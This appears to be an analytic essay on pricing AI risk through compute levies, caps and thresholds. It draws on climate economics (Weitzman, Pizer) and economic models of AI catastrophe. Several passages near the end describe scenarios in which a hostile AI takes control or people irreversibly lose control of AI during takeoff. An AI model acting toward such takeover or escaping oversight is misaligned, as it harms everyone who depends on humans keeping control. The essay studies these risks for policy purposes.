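| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly fall in compute | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models | 6-fold | 15 months |
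| MIRI, median | The cheapest models to match a given level | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | The cheapest models to match a given level | 60-fold | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure leaves out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened. The MIRI figures describe catching up, which is easier than going first because a follower can copy published methods and learn from the leader's outputs. The slower rates matter more for a levy on the most advanced developers, while the faster ones indicate how soon others can afford the same capability.

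The rest of the disagreement comes from weak data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Trend lines drawn through the cheapest models often rest on a handful of points, and one such line implied a 30,000-fold gain. Statistical models avoid this problem but need strong assumptions, such as that every developer's methods are equally good at any given time. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. The paper's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

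If carbon dioxide behaved like this, a tonne emitted this year might warm the planet three or sixty times as much as a tonne emitted last year, and nobody would know which. To keep the levy on a given capability constant, an official would have to raise the price per FLOP by the same factor each year. After two years, the price would have to be 9 times higher on the lowest estimate in the table and 3,600 times higher on the highest. A fixed cap on FLOPs would allow more capability each year by the same factor.

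*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older networks they replaced. In the experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient with 10^15 FLOP of training and 26 times more efficient with 3 × 10^16. If the biggest improvements help mainly in large runs, limiting the size of runs would also slow efficiency gains, which would strengthen the case for a cap. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, about a hundred million times less than a leading training run, so they are weak evidence about the models a regulator would worry about.

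### Compute that a count of training leaves out

Reasoning models also do better on many tasks when they use more compute to answer, and the developer or the user can choose how much. An ordinary 500-token answer was estimated earlier to take 10^15 FLOP. If a user lets a model use 10,000 times as much on one hard problem, that takes 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's rules for the most capable models begin.

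*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained with less compute than a legal threshold could match models above it by using more compute at inference. For now, many of the techniques for doing this stop helping after a point. A model as capable as GPT-4 couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute without much more research. The paper suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models that developers have post-trained to benefit from long reasoning.

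Most compute is also used for something other than training finished models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that companies use about four times as much compute for inference as for training. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes press reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than inference or final training runs. These accounts may count training differently, but on either one, a levy on final training runs would miss most of the industry's compute.

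Distillation causes a different problem, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and give it much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of a language model called BERT and took 3% of the compute. Regulators could count the large model's compute as part of the small one's, much as the EU counts the emissions from making imported steel. But each batch of steel produces its own emissions, whereas a thousand small models can learn from the same large model. Adding the large model's full compute to each small model's count would treat them all as leading models, while adding none of it would let developers use distillation to avoid the levy.

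*Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways, collected by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a leading model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model (train it further for a particular purpose), reuse parts of existing models, or enlarge a model it has already trained.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use the model without any training compute. According to Epoch AI, open models that run on a personal computer match the capabilities of the best commercial models in less than a year. If a dangerous capability spreads that quickly, a levy on the first training run delays its spread by only months, unless the developers of open models pay the levy too.

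### One model, two products

Two AI products with the same training compute and ability can pose different risks. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. A compute levy would be the same for both because they share the same training, but a customer who wants help with a cyberattack will get more of it from the version that refuses less.

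Some of the danger is the same for both products. A thief who stole the weights could ignore the safeguards around them, and a fault in the model's behaviour during Anthropic's own work would not depend on the name it is sold under. The risk of misuse by customers differs, because it depends on whom the company sells to and what it blocks. The risk multiplier in Christoph's permit scheme could reflect this difference if it applied to each product released, but his scheme attaches permits to the training run.

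### Compute thresholds in law

Governments already use training compute to regulate AI, though not to set a price. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) traces the first legal threshold to an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Three later laws are now the most important.

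| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | The developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Firms with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. |
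| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | The duties are close to California's, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident, against 15 days in California. |

None of these laws charges anything for compute, and none places a duty on inference, as *Beyond Training* points out. Because the threshold can misclassify models, the EU lets a developer above it argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and lets the European Commission add a model below it to the list.

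Pistillo and colleagues defend compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and officials can check the figure afterwards. A compute threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford large runs. But they want the threshold to trigger only closer scrutiny, because compute doesn't capture every risk. They also want governments to update it, because better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs.

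*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A threshold would have to rise at that rate to keep covering only the leading models, but fall by a factor of three to sixty each year to keep covering every model with a given dangerous ability. A single number can't do both, so officials updating a threshold have to choose which group of models to cover.

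### Regulating firms instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would stop counting each model's compute and regulate large developers instead. The rules would cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passed a certain level. The United States already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their risky products change so fast. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

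Their main example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many leading models at maths and coding, yet they think it almost certainly fell below the vetoed Californian bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. A rule for large developers would have covered it because OpenAI built it. Such a rule can also cover dangers not tied to a single model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems or a rival stealing its research methods.

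Like compute thresholds, a spending test would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model from someone else's, because it would spend too little to qualify. The test would also have to exclude firms that spend a great deal on AI for weather forecasting or sorting parcels. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the most sophisticated general systems and accept that rules for models and for uses still have some place.

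California already combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. Its law covers only companies with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties also depend on the company's revenue. Spending would be a better test than revenue, because a start-up can spend billions on training before it sells anything.

A firm-based rule is easier to defend as a basis for inspections than for a levy. If a government charged developers in proportion to their AI spending, it would tax safety research at the same rate as a dangerous training run. If it charged a flat fee per firm, a developer could train another dangerous model without paying a higher fee.

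### Counting the operations

Compute is fairly easy to measure, and measurement is the first of the usual lessons from carbon markets. Most plants in the EU's carbon market calculate their emissions by multiplying the fuel they burned by its carbon content, rather than measuring the gas that leaves the chimney. A data centre can similarly calculate the compute it supplied by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran, and its rental records show who used them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer would notify its government before a large training run and the company renting out the chips would check the notice before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible.

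Someone still has to decide which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several open questions:

- Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. Should the compute used to write that text count?
- Large runs often fail and restart from an earlier point. Should the repeated part count twice?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, is that training or inference?
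- If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, should the next model built on that design count as above the threshold too?

Officials could settle each of these questions by decree, but different states could settle them differently, and every answer gives developers a reason to move compute into whatever category doesn't count. Operations also differ in precision. A chip can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit numbers, yet both kinds count equally in a simple total.

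Checking gets harder when the developer or the data centre doesn't cooperate. Inspectors could fit tamper-detecting meters that record how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. For example, 10,000 of the leading chips of 2022, each drawing 700 watts, would use about 17 gigawatt-hours in 100 days. With that reading and a list of the chips, an inspector could be confident that nobody had used them for a run much larger than 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But the inspector couldn't tell from the meters what the chips had computed. Constant traffic between the chips may suggest large-scale training, but reinforcement learning needs less traffic, and developers can spread that kind of training over several sites.

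A developer can avoid a compute levy by renting chips in a country that has none. Officials can inspect a shipment of steel when it arrives, but a finished model can cross the border as a file. Countries that distrust each other would also want proof that neither had tampered with the meters. One possible solution is to build the checks into the chips, but experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree about whether that would work between rival states. The optimists think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the pessimists think it is impossible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that, as efficiency improves, inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute to detect training to a given level of capability, or monitor a large share of it from the start.

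### Choosing whom to inspect and setting a price

An approximate measure is good enough for deciding which models to inspect. If an inspection costs €2 million, inspecting a harmless model wastes €2 million. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, officials can still find it by other means, such as a test score, the developer's size or a report from an employee. They can also change the threshold as they learn.

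A price has no such second step, because the FLOP count alone sets the charge. At €1 million per 10^24 FLOP, a developer would pay €100 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. With a method 41 times as efficient, the gap that Mertens and colleagues found, it would pay about €2.4 million for an equally capable model. Both models would pose much the same danger, so at least one of the charges would be far from matching the harm.

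Charging for training compute also makes it a worse measure of risk. A developer has little reason to redesign its model to stay below the threshold for a €2 million inspection, but to avoid a €100 million levy it would spend up to €100 million on distillation, longer reasoning or a data centre abroad, none of which makes the model safer. Carbon prices work because most ways of cutting the bill also cut warming. The higher the price on training compute, the more developers would gain by getting capability from compute that the levy doesn't count.

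A multiplier for risk could correct some of this, but only if it varied a great deal. In the earlier permit example, multipliers ran from 0.8 to 1.5, less than a twofold difference, and differences in efficiency alone can be twenty times larger than that. If the multipliers varied enough, the evaluators' judgement would decide nearly the whole bill, and the FLOP count would do little more than identify the developers whose models they need to evaluate.

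## Economic theory on pricing harms that come all at once

Even with a perfect measure of danger, a government would have to choose between a levy and a cap. If officials knew every cost and harm, the choice wouldn't matter, because any cap has a matching levy that leads to the same result. Officials never know that much. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which choice costs society less when officials guess wrong.

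### Levies against caps

Suppose a government wants a factory to cut its emissions by 50 tonnes. It expects the fiftieth tonne to cost €100 to avoid and to do €100 of harm if emitted, and each further tonne to cost €2 more to avoid than the one before. But the factory's costs are equally likely to turn out €20 a tonne higher or lower than expected.

Under a cap, the factory cuts 50 tonnes whether its costs are high or low. Under a levy of €100, it cuts 40 tonnes if its costs are high and 60 if they are low. The best cut lies between the cap's result and the levy's, at a point that depends on how quickly the harm from one more tonne changes as emissions change. If that harm changes by €0.50 with each tonne, the best cut when costs are high is 42 tonnes, which is closer to the levy's 40. If it changes by €4, the best cut is about 47 tonnes, which is closer to the cap's 50.

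| Policy | Cut if costs are high | Average loss if harm changes by €0.50 a tonne | Average loss if harm changes by €4 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy of €100 | 40 tonnes | €5 | €133 |
| Cap | 50 tonnes | €80 | €33 |
| Cap with a price range of €90 to €110 | 45 tonnes | €11 | €8 |

The losses are measured against the best cut. Weitzman's formula gives the levy's advantage over the cap:

Δ = (σ² / 2C″²) × (C″ + B″)

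σ² is the variance of the government's error about costs (20², or 400). C″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is 2. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit of cutting, which is negative because each tonne cut prevents less harm than the one before. The levy is €75 better than the cap when B″ is −0.5 and €100 worse when B″ is −4. So a levy does better than a cap when marginal cost is steeper than marginal damage, and worse when it is flatter.

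Errors in estimating the harm don't appear in the formula because they usually hurt both policies equally. But when the cost of cutting back and the harm it prevents rise together, a levy leads firms to cut less just when cutting would do the most good, which strengthens the case for a cap. This is probably true of AI. A breakthrough that makes large training runs more profitable makes it more costly for a developer to give one up, and it may well make the resulting model more dangerous.

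The number of firms also matters, because when thousands of firms respond to a levy and their costs vary independently, their errors mostly cancel out. For n similar firms whose costs have a correlation of ρ, Weitzman's result in effect multiplies B″ by ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With 10,000 firms and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.2, so marginal damage must be more than five times as steep as marginal cost for a cap to be the better choice. Five AI developers that buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of engineers might have a correlation of 0.8. The multiplier is then 0.84, and the threshold falls to about 1.2 times. These correlations are guesses, but having so few developers removes much of the usual case for a levy.

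The last row of the table shows a type of hybrid that Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*. The government issues tradable licences, as under a cap. A firm can emit more than its licences allow if it pays a fixed charge, here €110, for each extra tonne, and the government pays it a smaller sum, here €90, for each licence it leaves unused. If the factory's costs are high, it cuts 45 tonnes and pays the charge on the other five. If its costs are low, it cuts 55 and collects €90 on each of the extra five tonnes. The price of a licence therefore stays between €90 and €110, as it would in a carbon market with a price collar.

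In the example, the hybrid has the smallest loss when damage is steep and comes close to the levy when damage is flat. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) describes the hybrid as a stepped price schedule in which firms may trade the unused parts of their steps. Trading keeps the cuts where they are cheapest, as under an ordinary cap. The paper also describes a simpler solution for a single firm, which is to charge a price that rises along the damage curve. The firm then picks the right level of emissions whatever its costs are. This doesn't work neatly with several firms, because the damage depends on their total emissions and each firm would face a different price.

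### What a threshold does to the damage curve

With a threshold harm, marginal damage is close to zero up to a certain level and enormous just past it. Because damage rises so steeply at the threshold, Weitzman's rule should clearly favor a cap. His extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering each airline to supply a few would cost more than offering a price for flights, because some airlines can spare planes more cheaply than others. But if the price attracted too few planes, the rescue would fail.

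William Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested whether the same holds for the climate. He adapted DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, and ran it over more than a thousand combinations of uncertain costs, growth rates and climate responses. In the usual version, damage rises with the square of the warming, and six degrees of warming costs about 5% of world output. A tax then yields net benefits of $138 billion, compared with $20 billion for a cap.

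Pizer then made the damage rise with the twelfth power of the warming, so that warming below three degrees does almost no damage and warming above four destroys the economy. The best tax on a ton of carbon then rose from $35 in 2010 to more than $500 by 2060, compared with $8 to $30 before. The cap did better than the tax by more than $600 billion, as Weitzman's rule implies, but each policy was worth over $34 trillion, so the difference was less than 2%. The cap's advantage never exceeded 10% in any of the catastrophic cases he tried. He concluded that adopting some policy mattered much more than choosing the better one.

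A cap gained so little partly because it limits emissions and not temperature. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, so a government that wants to stay below three degrees has to leave a safety margin, by setting either a lower cap or a higher levy. A cap on compute would also need a margin, because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

Pizer's simulations also favoured the cap by assuming that everyone knew where the threshold was. In a separate calculation, he let it lie anywhere from three degrees below the pre-industrial temperature to nine degrees above it. Averaged over that range, expected damage rises smoothly, which weakens the argument for a cap. Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to cause a disaster either, which seems to support a levy, but experience with earlier runs changes the shape of the expected-damage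 curve.

### An invented example with training runs

The numbers in this example are made up, not estimates of AI risk. Suppose that a disaster would cause $100 trillion of harm if any training run exceeded a certain size. The size is unknown but equally likely to fall in each tenfold step between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP. Runs of up to 10^27 FLOP have proved safe, which leaves three steps. A first run of 10^28 FLOP covers one of them, so it has a one-in-three chance of causing the disaster, and its expected harm is about $33 trillion.

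| Largest run so far | Next run | Chance of disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10^27 | none | none |
| 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.4% | $1.4 trillion |
| 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 | 10% | $10 trillion |
| 10^27 | 10^28 | 33% | $33 trillion |
| 10^28, safely | 10^28 | none | none |
| 10^28, safely | 10^29 | 50% | $50 trillion |

A second training run of 10^28 operations adds no harm, because if the first was safe, so is the second, and if the first was not, the harm has already happened. Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, does about as much harm as the one before.

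Expected harm is zero up to 10^27 FLOP, because earlier runs have ruled out a threshold below that size. Just past it, the next 10^24 FLOP adds about $14 billion of expected harm. The expected-harm curve therefore has a sharp corner at a known point, which uncertainty doesn't smooth as it does in Pizer's calculation. Weitzman's rule then favours a limit at the size of the largest safe run.

The harm from each additional 10^24 FLOP then falls, to about $1.4 billion by the time a run reaches 10^28. This makes a flat price per FLOP work especially badly, because a developer that can afford to pass the corner has little reason to stop soon after it. Weitzman notes that a planner may be unable to find any price that leads to the desired quantity when curves bend the wrong way, as they do here.

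A cap on total compute fails for a different reason, which is that it doesn't limit the size of any single run. If developers hold allowances for 10^28 FLOP between them, they could make ten runs of 10^27, all safe, or one run of 10^28, which carries the $33 trillion. A flat levy has the same flaw. At the €1 million per 10^24 FLOP used earlier, the bill is €10 billion either way. Trading allowances could make matters worse, since the developer that most wants a record-sized run may outbid everyone else.

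A levy could match the harm if it applied only to training runs that set a new compute record. The developer of the first 10^28 run would pay $33 trillion, and the next developer to train at that scale would pay nothing. The rising price schedule of Kennedy and colleagues would work here even with several developers, because the harm depends on the size of a single run and not on total compute. But no developer could pay $33 trillion, which is about the annual output of the United States, so in practice the levy would be a ban.

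If the potential disaster is smaller, developers can afford a levy on record-size training runs, but each would rather let a rival pay it and go first. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) studies someone who draws down a natural reserve without knowing how low it can go before it collapses. Each new low reveals more about where the tipping point is but also risks reaching it. A record training run does the same, and if it goes well, every rival learns for free that runs of that size are safe. The levy would therefore slow progress at the frontier, which might be what the government wants, but it might also prevent some runs whose benefits exceed their risks.

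The example assumes that any disaster would become apparent soon after the run, because otherwise an apparently safe record is weak evidence of safety. It also assumes that training methods stay the same. If methods become three times more efficient in a year, which is one of the slower published rates, then next year's run of 10^28 FLOP does as much as a run of 3 × 10^28 would have done this year. That run carries a 24% chance of disaster, or $24 trillion of expected harm, even though it doesn't break any record in FLOP.

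### The first firm past the frontier and the firms behind it

In 2023, two writers made a version of this argument when they proposed a tax on training data to slow progress towards dangerous AI. They based the tax on a model's parameter count multiplied by the bytes of data used to train it. At a rate that charged $1 billion for a model the size of GPT-3, the tax on a small network that detects skin cancer would be 73 cents.

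A reader objected that carbon taxes suit a world with many emitters that each do harm in proportion to their emissions, whereas in AI the first company to train a new generation of model does most of the harm, because it pushes the frontier forward. Once that model exists, charging another company $1 billion to train an older kind of model makes little difference to the risk of catastrophe. The reader suggested taxing only models above some fraction of the largest one, such as 30%, and charging more the further they go beyond it. But the reader thought fewer than five firms could realistically win the race, and that requiring permission from an international body would work better than any tax.

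The objection holds for the harm that depends on records but not for misuse, which increases with the number of companies that hold a dangerous model. Each holder has employees who might steal it, customers who might abuse it and servers that someone might break into. Suppose each holder has an independent 2% chance a year of letting the model reach someone who causes a disaster with it. The yearly chance of at least one disaster is then 2% with one holder and about 18% with ten. The tenth holder adds 1.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the first.

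For misuse, therefore, each additional holder resembles an additional tonne of carbon dioxide. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) makes the related point that when a firm releases a model that makes cyberattacks easier, the victims bear most of the cost, and the firm doesn't fully account for that cost when deciding on release and access.

A levy that dealt with both dangers would charge the developer that sets a record and every company that holds or releases a dangerous model. The charge for holding could be the same for everyone, with a discount for good security. Neither charge would depend on total FLOP. If a developer publishes the weights, the government would have to charge for the publication instead.

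### When the expected loss has no limit

All of these levies are based on a dollar estimate of the harm from the disaster, such as $100 trillion. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the expected loss from some disasters may have no limit, in which case no levy based on it makes sense.

Weitzman's argument starts with how little anyone knows about rare events. On a bell curve with a known average and spread, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above average is about one in 3.5 million. Someone with only six past observations, which is more than anyone has for AI catastrophes, must estimate both the average and the spread from them. The chance that the next result lands more than five estimated standard deviations above the estimated average is then roughly one in 350. Uncertainty about the spread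 makes the tail fatter, meaning that extreme results are more likely. More data thins the tail, but Weitzman showed that learning from evidence doesn't remove the problem where extreme outcomes are possible and nobody can put firm limits on the damage.

An extra euro matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and economists commonly assume that halving a person's consumption makes an extra euro four times as valuable to them. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of cutting consumption to a tenth of its present level, a 0.1% chance of cutting it to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance of cutting it to a thousandth, and so on.

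| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of an extra euro, compared with today | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total has no limit. A society that followed this calculation would give up almost everything it has today to protect itself against the catastrophe. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. With a thin tail, the chances would shrink faster than the values grow, and the total would be finite.

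Nordhaus (2010) replied that the expected loss grows without limit only under limited conditions on the shape of the uncertainty and how strongly people dislike risk. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued that it makes little sense to let the value of an extra euro rise without limit, and that once this value has an upper bound, the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail. He added that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one, because it may put more probability on moderately bad outcomes.

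These replies defeat the claim of an infinite loss, but they don't show which finite figure to use. If the value of an extra euro can't exceed 10,000 times its value today, the total in the example is about 12. With a bound of 1,000,000 times, the total is about 122. The choice of bound therefore changes the levy tenfold, even though the evidence about the catastrophe is the same. Weitzman (2011) didn't defend every detail of his mathematics, and wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the particular form he had given them.

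A government can set policy without estimating what a disaster would cost by deciding how large a risk to accept and working backwards to a limit. Weitzman takes a similar approach to climate change in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, which values limits on greenhouse gases as insurance against extreme warming. In the invented example, a government that accepted a 1% chance of disaster from each record would let a developer exceed 10^27 FLOP by about 7%. The government would still need some idea of where the threshold might lie.

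Small steps alone don't remove the danger. After about forty such records, developers would reach 10^28 FLOP, and the chance of a disaster along the way would still be one in three. Going slowly helps only if a run can produce warning signs before a disaster, or if people use the time between runs to improve safeguards.

### When to limit each run

A limit on the size of each run works better than a tax when harm jumps once a run passes some size and officials can't tell how much a developer would pay to exceed it. It works better than a cap on total compute when the danger depends on the largest run rather than the sum of all runs.

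A ceiling is also easier to enforce than a price. Weitzman noted in 1974 that a price is at a disadvantage when it is expensive to measure output exactly but cheap to run a pass-or-fail check. An inspector enforcing a ceiling only needs to know whether a run exceeded it. There would also be few runs to check, because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

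Officials would have to lower the ceiling as training methods improve. The ceiling also doesn't limit how many companies hold a dangerous model, so a charge on each holder suits the risk of misuse better.

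## What economic models of AI risk imply for a levy

Every levy considered so far needs a figure for the harm. Climate officials can use the social cost of carbon, which is the harm in money that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does over its years in the atmosphere. Economists estimate it by running a model of the climate and the economy with and without the extra tonne, then adding up the difference in damage, discounted to today's value.

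The US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate of the social cost of carbon dioxide in 2023 was about $190 a tonne. The equivalent for AI, as in the earlier calculation for a single training run, would be the increase in the probability of catastrophe from one more unit of compute, multiplied by the cost of the catastrophe.

Economists have built several models of AI risk in recent years, and most of them deal with the cost.

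### What avoiding extinction is worth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as society uses it, but each year of use brings a chance δ that everyone dies. Society should stop when

v = g/δ

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v at about 6 today, in line with what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. If δ is 1%, a year of AI costs society the equivalent of 6% of its consumption and brings a gain of 10%, so society should go ahead. If δ is 2%, the cost is 12%, and it should never start.

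As people get richer, v rises, so a society that starts will eventually want to stop. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, a society facing a 1% annual risk should carry on for 40 years, by which time it would be 55 times richer and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If halving a person's consumption makes an extra euro four times as valuable, as in the earlier example of fat tails, society should stop after four and a half years, when it would be about 57% richer and would have run a risk of about 4%. Jones also finds that society should accept much larger risks if AI lengthens lives, because AI would then save lives as well as endanger them.

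Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare whole futures, including one in which a benevolent AI makes the economy grow as fast as computer hardware improves and others in which a hostile AI takes control and humanity dies out, at once or later. For a one-off risk p, the comparison comes down to whether

(1 − p) × value of the future with AI > value of the future without it

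How much AI risk a society should accept depends mostly on whether there is a limit to how good life can get. If life at today's consumption is worth 6 on some scale and life with unlimited wealth is worth 7, a society whose consumption would otherwise stay the same should accept a risk of up to 14% to become infinitely rich. If ordinary growth would make people ten times richer anyway, life without AI is worth about 6.9, and the acceptable risk falls to 1.4%.

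Growiec and Prettner conclude that a government acting for everyone would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if it couldn't remove the risk. That preference would not hold if welfare were unlimited, but even then the government would pay heavily to reduce the risk.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) bases its estimate on the value American agencies place on preventing one death, roughly $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output. But the right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes, which Jones has to assume. He finds that spending at least 1% of output a year can be justified even if people place no value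 on future generations.

A treasury could use these results to set a budget for safety research but not a levy, because they value the risk from AI as a whole. In Jones's model, society either uses AI for another year or stops, and can't choose to use half as much compute.

### Waiting to learn

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a danger that society learns about over time. In their *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), industries can switch to a new technology that is more productive but may turn out to be harmful. If the harm appears, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back. In simplified form, an industry should switch when

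yearly gain > p × λ × D

where p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance that a dangerous technology reveals itself, and D is the loss to society if the industry is stuck with it. Each quiet year lowers p. If p starts at 50% and λ is 10%, then p is about 27% after ten quiet years and 12% after twenty.

The best path for adoption is therefore gradual, and it usually speeds up as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress calls for slower adoption if the possible damage rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, because an industry that can't switch back would be stuck with a more harmful technology.

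Firms that ignore part of D switch too early. A tax on using the technology slows them down, but a uniform rate across industries generally can't restore the best path. It has the same flaw as the flat levy in the earlier example, which stopped the harmless weather model and let the dangerous system go ahead. A levy on training compute is even less selective, because the developer pays it before anyone knows which industries will use the model.

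### Limiting the monthly danger

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gets closer to a levy on compute, because compute is the main input in his models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a lab that divides its compute among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. The model covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that beats top human experts at almost everything. The hazard, or monthly danger of catastrophe, is

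hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a model of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger of each step up in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows with safety research and makes every later model safer. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, which are that takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning that people irreversibly lose control of AI. He then asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the risk of catastrophe from each of three companies at about 1.6% a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year, so that a foreign rival can't overtake.

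Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from the final model would be 57 times the ceiling. Even if the lab did only safety research, it would need at least 17 months to reduce the hazard to the ceiling, and the deadline allows 30 months in total. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

He also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research and then develops its models on the original timetable, a year late. By then its stock of chips has quadrupled, so it can keep to the timetable with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest for safety. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services and get no services for the first 30 months.

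Gan compares six rules, none of which is a tax, and doesn't convert risk into money, so the model gives no price for a levy. It does show why a price would be hard to set. A levy on capability research would slow it down, much like a rule in the model that holds such research to 7.7% of compute. If safety research achieves nothing, that rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer running dangerous models without learning how to make them safer.

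The right levy would also change during the takeoff period, since a charge that was well judged in the first month could do harm in the seventeenth. On Gan's figures, a month's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points if the lab then resumes its old path. From about the sixteenth month, a pause raises the probability, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

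### The external cost of racing

An AI developer that speeds up may push its rivals to speed up too, and to cut their safety work to do so, whereas a cement works that burns more coal doesn't push others to burn more. The developer doesn't bear the cost of the extra danger from its rivals, so that danger is an external cost, on top of the danger from its own models.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm has limited resources and splits them:

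speed + safety = resources

Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff. Dziuda's explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

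In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect a player's decision to deploy. Every player suffers the loss whoever deploys first, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. A levy would affect the decision, because only the firm that deploys pays it. This is a good argument for charging AI developers, and it doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe would be.

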